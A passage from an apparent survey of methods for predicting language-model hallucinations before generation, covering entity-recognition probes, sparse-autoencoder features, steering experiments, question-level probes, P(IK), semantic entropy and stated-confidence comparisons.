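Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used these early stages to predict how many questions about an entity a model would answer correctly. Their probe, KEEN, needs only the entity's name:

1. The model processes a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon". Software records the activations at the last token of the name in three neighboring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model.
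2. The software rescales every number to lie between 0 and 1, relative to the values for other entities, and averages the three vectors into a single vector z.
3. The probe converts a weighted sum of the numbers in z to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(θ · z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the list of weights. The training target is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. For example, Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so his target was 0.67. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between the score and the target.

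Gottesman and Geva generated about five questions for each of 3,472 entities from PopQA and tested their probe, KEEN, on entities it had not seen. Across six models, KEEN's score had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. KEEN accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy between entities, and page views for 6% to 10%. With so few questions per entity, measured accuracy is noisy, so even a perfect estimate of the model's knowledge would not correlate perfectly with it.

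When KEEN was trained on biographies written by the models, its scores had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Training it on short questions instead still gave a correlation of about 0.6 on the biographies, so the signal isn't specific to one kind of task.

Some of KEEN's advantage may come from detecting the type of entity. When Gottesman and Geva translated the activations into words, "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were among the words that raised the score. The models were more accurate about politicians, athletes and films than about the average entity, and a probe can use this without detecting anything about a particular entity. None of the baselines used the type of entity, so it is unclear how much of the correlation would remain among, say, politicians alone.

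KEEN also gives every question about an entity the same score. It might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended. Mention counts have the same weakness.

A model's activations can also contain information that it fails to use in its answers. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. On average, accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of these, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the middle-layer activations for the name into the second-to-last layer, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the information was still there but the later layers had stopped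 using it to produce answers.

### Features for known and unknown entities

KEEN spreads its estimate over thousands of weights, so it doesn't show which part of the activations indicates recognition. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for individual components that do, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions:

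x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the amount of that direction present at a given token, and b is a constant. Training penalizes nonzero amounts, so only a few directions are active at any token. Researchers call these directions features, and many are active mainly on text about a single concept.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored every feature separately for each type of entity, subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones. As the best known-entity feature, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so it had to work for all of them. They found the best unknown-entity feature by reversing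 the subtraction.

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature activates on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature activates on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features influence answers by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-entity feature added, it refused nearly all of them, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about. Preventing the model's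 layers from adding anything to the activations in the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals.

The features also affected recall. Certain attention heads move an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered that weight even for known names.

A model can recognize an entity and still be wrong about it, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors, excluding refusals. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, they found a feature that is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Its activation just before the answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

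### A default refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognition determines whether Claude answers. A circuit that is active by default leads Claude to reply that it has too little information. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities suppresses that circuit and Claude answers. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the feature, so Claude declines. When Anthropic's researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, Claude fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

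The same error can happen without any intervention when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has learned little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write.

If this account is right, a model that can decline should fabricate most often about half-known subjects. The invented figures below show why.

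| Recognition | Questions attempted | Wrong among attempts | Fabrications per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 95% | 5 |
| Partial | 70% | 50% | 35 |
| Strong | 98% | 5% | 5 |

The model nearly always declines to answer about unknown names, so a predictor that assigns more risk to weaker recognition would wrongly rank those names as the riskiest. GPT-4 fit this pattern in the test by Sun and colleagues, giving fewer false answers about the rarest entities than about the most popular ones. A model that always answers should instead fabricate more as recognition weakens.

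### Doubts about the steering evidence

Steering also works in newer models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, added or subtracted a familiarity direction at a single layer of Gemma-4-12B. Steering toward unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate for well-known Polish entities from 24% to 100%, and steering toward familiarity lowered the rate for unknown ones from 73% to zero.

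Steering can push a feature far beyond its normal range. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activation vectors, and Anthropic's interventions also had to be strong compared with normal feature values. An edit of that size might trigger a refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the features from Gemma 2 2B at natural values. They took the value of the unknown-entity feature from a question about an unknown entity and copied it into a matching question about a known one. They then calculated how much of the normal difference in abstention came with it:

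share transferred = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (abstention for unknown entities − abstention for known entities)

A share of 1 would mean that the feature's value is enough to reproduce the whole difference. Che and Li confirmed that strong steering causes refusals, but copying natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference. To check the method, they ran a similar test on a direction linked to refusing instructions, where natural values did change the model's behavior.

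Che and Li tested a broader measure of recognition, using the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for unknown entities into questions about known ones strongly affected abstention, while copying the value for known entities into questions about unknown ones had a weak effect. In Gemma, copying from known to unknown had the stronger effect. The single features are probably not the main cause of refusal, and the mechanism may differ between models.

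This matters less for prediction than for control. A feature can predict an error without causing it, but adjusting the feature can prevent fabrications only if it is part of their cause.

### Recognition without refusal

A model can also answer confidently about an invented name even when its internal state distinguishes that name from real ones. Brzezinka tested 12 models from four families on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented ones. In every family, a probe on the last token of the question separated real names from invented ones, but only Gemma-4-12B refused without steering. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, although a judge model marked only 16% of its answers correct even for the most popular tenth of the subjects.

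*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among a range of models asked about people. Some often declined when they did not recognize a name, while others always wrote a confident biography.

Telling real names from invented ones is also easier than estimating how much a model knows about a real person. In the two model families with special training on Polish text, Brzezinka's probe scores rose with the subject's page views (average Spearman correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). The correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3, where the probe distinguished real writers from invented ones but gave famous and obscure writers almost the same score.

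### False answers produced by recall

A model can recognise a subject, recall something about it and still answer wrongly. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in the training data. That association can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

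To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama completed 3,506 correctly and 8,787 incorrectly. To find out which wrong answers depended on the subject, the researchers blocked attention to the name, so that information about the person could not reach the end of the prompt. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after blocking, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

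JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum over all tokens of P × log2(P / M). The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. With only two possible tokens, the divergence is 0.53 if blocking cuts the probability of one from 90% to 10%, and 0.002 if the cut is from 30% to 25%.

Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as a cutoff. They call a wrong answer with a higher divergence an associated hallucination, because it depends strongly on the subject, and one with a lower divergence an unassociated hallucination. Llama gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

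Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers inside Llama. The vectors at the person's name were about equally long in both cases, but up to 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations. At layer 25, the vectors at the end of the prompt pointed in varied directions for correct answers and associated hallucinations, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. The similarity was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, probably because little information about the person had reached the end of the prompt, so the vectors mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared.

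The researchers then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs for Llama, from test sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
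| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Only the probability of the answer token depends on the answer, and it does no better than chance on associated hallucinations. Comparing five sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones, so post-generation detectors that measure consistency are also poor at detecting associated hallucinations. Mistral's results were similar, with AUROCs across the five signals of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones.

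Some of this gap follows from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations because they depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, which removes one difference a detector could use. But page views were not used in the labeling, and they too separated only the unassociated hallucinations from correct answers. The table also shows that, on this dataset, the activations at the name improve on popularity by only 0.04 AUROC for unassociated hallucinations, a much smaller advantage than KEEN's correlations would suggest.

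### Training models to refuse

If the activations for two kinds of answer are nearly the same, training a model to refuse one and give the other should be difficult. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, the model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. It therefore did not distinguish between the last two groups.

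Training on associated hallucinations instead was much less effective. The model then refused only 33% of new prompts that had produced associated hallucinations, and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

### Which errors affect popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by page views. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of errors that are hard to detect.

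| Subjects | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Only about one error in 95 is associated for the least popular subjects, compared with 14 in 48 for the most popular. A detector that does well on a test dominated by obscure people may therefore do noticeably worse for users who ask mostly about famous ones.

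Cheang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that this contradicts earlier work linking popularity to hallucination. The total error rate still falls from 95% to 48% as popularity rises, and most errors about popular subjects are unassociated. The proportions may also differ in other settings, since the prompts covered only four facts about people and both models were small, from 2024 or earlier, and had no chat training.

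### Answers a model can decode but does not give

Models give some wrong answers even though the correct one can be detected inside them. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with one to eight billion parameters. For each failure, they checked whether the first token of the correct answer could be decoded from the middle layers. One of their methods, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show what the model would output if it stopped there. An answer counted as decodable if it scored higher than up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

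By this test, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. With two trained readers, the ranges were 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. A control reader trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%, about the rate expected by chance, since a random score beats eight alternatives one time in nine. All three real readers agreed on 10% to 16% of failures. Some of these could still be informed guesses, because a person's name can hint at a country even if the model never learned where the person was born.

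Ruscio and Thompson describe the final choice as a margin:

margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest competitor

If the margin is negative, the model picks the competing token, no matter how clearly the correct token showed up in earlier layers. Raising the model's support for the correct token to the level typical of cases it gets right made the model pick that token in 83% to 92% of failures, but only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were correct. This edit can't be used as a correction method because it requires knowing the answer.

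The wording of the prompt can determine which token the model produces, as Jiang and colleagues also found for facts that Llama 2 knew. Ruscio and Thompson collected cases in which a model answered a question correctly in one prompt format and failed in another. Copying activations from the successful run into the late layers of the failed one recovered the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%. A mention count or a score based only on the name would be the same for both formats, so it could not have predicted which one would fail.

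Larger models also fail to use facts they have. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one out. A description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, with the added fact that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because text about relativity mentions him so often. On 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

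Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the wrong association being more frequent in the training data. Their proof assumes that the rest of the description does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. The errors are still clear, and a recognition score would predict them poorly because the model usually recognises both scientists. Other questions that models get wrong name no entity. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away, even though the car must be there to be washed.

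### What recognition can and cannot flag

Weak recognition is a good reason to search for information or decline to answer, because it indicates an invented name or a subject the model has barely encountered. Strong recognition is much less informative. If a filter blocked every unassociated hallucination in the Llama experiment and let everything else through, six of every 100 answers about the least popular subjects would remain, and one of those six would be wrong. For the most popular subjects, 66 would remain, and 14 of them (21%) would be wrong.

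A real recognition filter would do worse than this, especially for popular subjects. Many of the unassociated hallucinations it would need to catch involve a familiar person but an unfamiliar fact, such as the name of Einstein's landlord. A predictor needs information about the whole question, not just the familiar person's name, to catch these.

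## Reading error risk from the model's activations

A question probe estimates error risk from the activations at the last token of a question, before the model writes anything. By that token, attention may have combined the name with the requested fact, so the activations can differ between a question about Einstein's birthday and one about his first landlord. KEEN or a count of mentions would give both questions the same score.

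### Building a question probe

The basic recipe has six steps:

1. Collect several thousand questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones users will ask.
2. Have the model answer each question, once or several times, and grade the answers. The label is either "right" or "wrong", or the share of answers that were wrong.
3. Run the model on each question without letting it answer, and store the activations at the last token for every layer.
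4. Split the questions into training, validation and test sets.
5. Train one probe per layer on the training questions, and choose the layer whose probe does best on the validation questions.
6. Measure AUROC and calibration on the test questions, which must play no part in the earlier choices.

If h is the stored vector, w a list of learned weights and b a constant, the simplest probe is

risk = σ(w · h + b)

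where σ is the same function that KEEN uses to turn a sum into a number between 0 and 1.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a typical recent example, stores 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, one for the input and one for each of 28 layers. Before training the probe, it rescales the numbers and compresses each vector to 16 values, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set. It calculates the rescaling and compression from the training questions alone, so that no information about the test questions leaks into the probe.

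The best layer to probe varies. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and found that the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. For probes applied before the answer, the median best layer was 19 of 28 in the smallest model, 25 of 36 in the next and 53 of 64 in the largest.

A probe can also predict errors by picking up a simple property of the query, such as its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the length of a programming task alone predicted better than chance whether the model's code would work, so it subtracted from each activation the part that length could explain and trained the probe on the remainder. Question format and topic need similar checks, but these are harder because neither is a single number.

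### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. They added an extra output, called a value head, and read its score at the last token. They also fine-tuned the rest of the model, which an ordinary probe leaves unchanged, so the activations could change to suit the prediction.

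The training set was based on 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, it contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". This has the same effect as a single copy with a target of 0.67.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions, and its scores were well calibrated. The test counted a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 sampled answers were right. Because one lucky or unlucky sample made little difference, the ceiling on predicting individual sampled answers doesn't apply, and the figure isn't directly comparable with AUROCs for single answers.

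P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the score was 18%. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%, although they had trained the value head only on questions without articles. A predictor that had only learned to give rodeo questions low scores would not have produced this increase.

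The predictor could still have learned which questions are hard for any model. To test this, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training text and compared scores on the 650 questions that only model A answered correctly and the 826 that only model B did. Model A's average score was 0.463 on its own successes and 0.408 on B's. Model B's was 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. Each score therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much. Some of the disagreements were probably luck, which would have made the difference smaller.

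### Seen news and 15 kinds of task

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its activations at the last token of the query. They first tested whether the network could predict if a query was about text in Llama 2 7B's training data. Each query gave only the headline of a BBC news story and asked for more details. Stories from 2020 stood in for text in the training data, and stories from 2024, after the model's release, stood in for text outside it. The network classified 80% of the queries correctly.

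The two sets of headlines had similar lengths and meanings but came from different years. A headline from 2024 can name people and events that weren't in the news in 2020, so the network may have detected unfamiliar names, as the probes in the previous section did, or just the period the headline came from. The test also assumes that the 2020 stories were in Llama 2's training data, which its developer hasn't published.

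The larger experiment covered 15 types of task, including question answering, translation and summarization, drawn from more than 700 datasets. The network predicted hallucination with 84% accuracy on average. It was right 83% of the time on question answering, 77% on translation and 96% on converting numbers.

These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice because of how Ji and colleagues labelled the responses. They used two automatic quality scores, one of them ROUGE-L, and a test in which a model judges whether one text implies another. A response counted as good only if the test was positive and both scores were above their medians, and as a hallucination only if the test was negative and both scores were below. Responses with mixed results got no label, so the figures leave out many of the hard questions that a real system has to score.

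Like the two-model test of P(IK), another comparison suggests that much of the signal reflects how difficult a query is for models in general. The researchers predicted Llama 2's hallucinations from the activations of another model, Mistral 7B, on the same queries. On each of the four tasks they tested, accuracy was only about 1.5 to 4 percentage points lower than with Llama 2's own activations.

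### Predicting disagreement instead of error

Grading requires an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided this by training probes to predict how much a model's answers to the same question would differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped those that implied each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" went into the same group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

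semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ. With groups of five, three and two answers, it is 1.03. The researchers converted these values into "high" and "low" labels and trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single vector, so sampling is necessary only for training.

Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, when placed at the end of the answer. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, so the activations indicate in advance whether the answers will vary. However, high entropy isn't the same as error. The probes also predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the questions were of a familiar kind, but the main results for wrong answers come from probes placed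 after the answer.

Semantic entropy also fails to detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy of those answers is 0. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would therefore miss many of the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues identified.

Some of the highest AUROCs were for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where even probes on the early layers did very well. Many BioASQ questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow only two meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues suspect that a probe can score well there just by recognizing the form of the question.

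### The error rate as a target

Correctness labels have a different problem if they come from a single answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, criticize the usual practice of grading the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

Suppose a model asked for a birthday gives the right date with probability 0.3 and seven wrong dates with probability 0.1 each. The greedy answer is right, so the question is labeled 0, meaning no error, yet 70% of sampled answers would be wrong. Conversely, a wrong answer may be the most likely single response even though several wordings of the right answer have a higher total probability. This mismatch matters only for systems that sample their answers. If a system always answers greedily, the greedy label is the right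 target for a predictor.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead use the error rate over N sampled answers as the target:

ŷ = (number of wrong answers) / N

They sample N = 10 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. They prove that this gives the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of error risk. Ten answers still give only a rough estimate for any one question. At a true risk of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14.

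P(IK) had already used a similar target, based on 30 samples. Miftakhova and Zaytsev say that this earlier work needs a proposed answer, but only a different method in the same paper does. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of models that state their confidence in words, also argues that confidence given before answering should reflect the chance of solving the problem, while confidence given afterwards should reflect whether that particular answer is right.

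Their probe also differs from the basic recipe in using every token of the prompt. It has a learned vector q, which determines how much weight each token's vector hⱼ gets:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / (exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ))

ĥ = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

risk = σ(w · ĥ + b)

In a small invented example, three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and q is (0, 1). The products q · hⱼ are 0, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the weighted average ĥ is about (0.33, 1.58). If w is (−1, 1) and b is 0, the risk is σ(1.24), or 0.78. With equal weights, the average would be (0.67, 1) and the risk would be 0.58. Attention lets the second token, which might be the end of an obscure name, count for more than the words around it.

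Training then adjusts q, w and b to bring the risk closer to the target. If seven of ten sampled answers were wrong, the target is 0.7, so the risk of 0.78 should fall slightly. If the target were instead a greedy label of 0, training would push the risk towards zero.

### Results on five models

The tests used five small open models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen3.5-9B and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. The questions came from three datasets, and every prompt included a passage and told the model to use "the information from the paragraph". SQuAD is a reading test whose answers are phrases from a Wikipedia paragraph, and HotpotQA asks multi-step questions. Natural Questions is often used to test a model's memory, but here each question came with its long reference answer as the passage. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can predict reading errors, rather than failures to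 recall facts from training.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Predictor | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no self-check before answering | 0.538 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
| Linear probe before the answer | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Attention probe before the answer, single-answer labels | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.622 |
| Attention probe before the answer, error-rate targets | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
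| Attention probe on the answer, error-rate targets | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.715 |

Attention improved prediction more than the new target did. But the linear probe uses the last layer and averages the vectors of all tokens, including those in the passage, which may dilute the signal from the few tokens that matter. A probe on the last token of a well-chosen layer and a text classifier trained on the same questions and passages would both have been stronger baselines. The study's only text baseline, the number of words in the prompt, had average AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.54.

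Changing the target from one graded answer to the error rate raised the average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03. The largest improvement was on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.544 to 0.625. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the published HotpotQA figures for the two targets are identical to four digits, so the average improvement on HotpotQA comes entirely from the other three models. Separate training runs would rarely give exactly the same result, so the table may repeat one set of figures.

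Miftakhova and Zaytsev also varied the number of answers sampled per question on HotpotQA. Increasing it from three to ten raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.591 for Llama 2 and from 0.525 to 0.583 for Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama 2's AUROC with ten answers is 0.655 in the main results, so differences between experiments can be larger than the effect of sampling more answers.

The new target can also make predictions worse. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, it lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570.

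Automatic rules graded the answers as correct or incorrect, so a refusal would count as an error. Refusals were probably uncommon, because the prompt included a passage and an instruction to answer briefly.

### What a probe loses by not seeing the answer

The last two rows of the table compare similar probes applied before and after the answer. Their AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, differs by 4.3 points on SQuAD, about 6.5 points on HotpotQA, and less than half a point on Natural Questions.

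Individual models varied widely around these averages. On SQuAD, the gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma to 10.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. On HotpotQA, it was 13.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Qwen3.5-9B, prediction worked as well before the answer as after it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the smaller gap on SQuAD to its short, tightly constrained answers. When the model has to combine facts, more of the uncertainty arises as it writes.

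The comparison probably understates the value of seeing the answer, because the post-generation probe uses only the activations at the answer's tokens, while a detector could also use the question's. That limitation may be why the probe for Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions scored 0.815 before the answer and only 0.773 after it, even though more information should not make the best possible detector worse.

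Mrykhin and Malykh provide some evidence on recall, since their TriviaQA prompts had no passage. Their method inserts a few learned vectors into the prompt, usually at the beginning, as if they were extra tokens. Training adjusts these vectors together with a linear probe but leaves the model itself unchanged. They tested it on TriviaQA, medical exam questions and mathematics with three sizes of Qwen3. In eight of the nine combinations, the method predicted errors better before the model answered than an ordinary linear probe did afterward.

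So a more flexible probe can make up for not seeing the answer, at least when compared with a simple method that does see it. But it requires an extra pass through the model. An ordinary probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas the inserted vectors change those activations, so the model must process the original question separately to answer it normally.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trains a probe on activations from after the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, then trains a second predictor to reproduce that estimate from activations before the answer. The second predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer, but it can't recover information that depends on which answer the model happens to sample.

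Estimating confidence before the model answers is also faster. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a pre-answer confidence estimate for Qwen3-8B took 25 to 44 milliseconds. A post-answer estimate took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model had to write its full response first.

### A score without training

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, offer a method that needs no graded questions. The prompt asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". The model doesn't have to write the reply. Software takes its scores for the two words, z_yes and z_no, and calculates

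P(YES) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

These scores normally come from the last layer at the last token. Chen and colleagues also apply the model's final step to earlier layers and tokens, as the logit lens does, and call the weighted average of the results Internal Confidence. Under the published formula and settings, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others together about 1%. The token weights fall off in the same way with distance from the last token.

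On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.647 for Phi-3-mini, 0.687 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.719 for Qwen2.5-14B. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.63. The averaging helped Llama most on TriviaQA, where using the last layer and token alone gave 0.554. It made no real difference for Phi-3-mini.

These scores are lower than the 0.864 for P(IK) on TriviaQA, though the models and labels differ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs worse than those that use the answer. They also report that it is better calibrated than its competitors, but their results don't support this. For Qwen on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence has a calibration error of 0.265, compared with 0.035 for a plain average over layers and tokens. Using the score as a probability would require correcting it with graded questions, which removes much of the advantage of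 skipping the training.

### Asking the model for its confidence

The approach that takes the least work is to ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly and use the number it gives. Kadavath and colleagues considered training models to output P(IK) in words, but early experiments showed no large benefit, so they used the value head instead. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether it could answer accurately, it was badly overconfident and answered yes nearly every time.

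Newer models are only slightly better at predicting whether they will answer correctly. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the probability that they would answer correctly before they answered. Their average AUROC on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA was 0.61, the same as the average for five open models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Kale compared the open models' stated confidence with probes on their activations. On the same factual questions, the best probes had an AUROC 0.11 higher and a calibration error 0.18 lower than the stated confidence. So the activations contained information about errors the models were about to make that their stated confidence left out. Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on GPT-5.4 or Claude, so it is unknown whether those models have a similar gap.

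### Questions about images

The same method works on models that take images as input. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 10,000 questions about pictures. Probes on the last token of the question had AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.93 for seven of the models and 0.61 for the eighth, FastVLM-7B. Probes that used only the image, before the model had combined it with the question, averaged 0.69.

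These are among the highest scores for any query-only predictor, but the test set makes them hard to interpret. It pools six benchmarks, two-thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the training and test questions come from the same pool. A probe can therefore raise its score a lot by recognizing the kinds of question that models usually get wrong. The results by subject suggest that this happened. Averaged over the eight models, the AUROC was 0.87 on all questions together but lower within each of the eight subject areas. It was 0.69 for questions about identity and general knowledge, which are closest to the factual questions in the other studies. For questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated 47% of the time, it was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

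### What access each method needs

Nearly all these methods need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models online don't normally provide. An assessor doesn't need them. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) presents an assessor called MetaUE, in which a separate text model converts the prompt into an embedding and a small network predicts the risk from it.

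MetaUE learns from an uncertainty score instead of correctness labels. The score is based on the target model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens while answering. With one choice of text model, MetaUE's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 across three question sets and two target models, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Zhu and colleagues also tried training on correctness for the Qwen model, and this worked better.

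| Method | Needed to build it | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | permission to fine-tune the model, graded samples | a run of the fine-tuned model |
| Linear or attention probe | activations, graded answers | activations |
| Semantic entropy probe | activations, ten ungraded samples per question | activations |
| Learned prompt vectors | the model's weights, graded answers | activations from an extra pass |
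| Internal Confidence | nothing | activations and the model's final step |
| Stated confidence | nothing | a short text reply |
| MetaUE | logits from sample answers | the question text |

Someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies can use only stated confidence or an assessor. MetaUE, as published, needs logits during training, but an assessor trained on graded answers, such as HalluciBot, does not. The company that runs the model can use any method in the table, and once it has the graded answers, a linear probe adds almost nothing to its costs.

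## Questions the model reasons about or looks up

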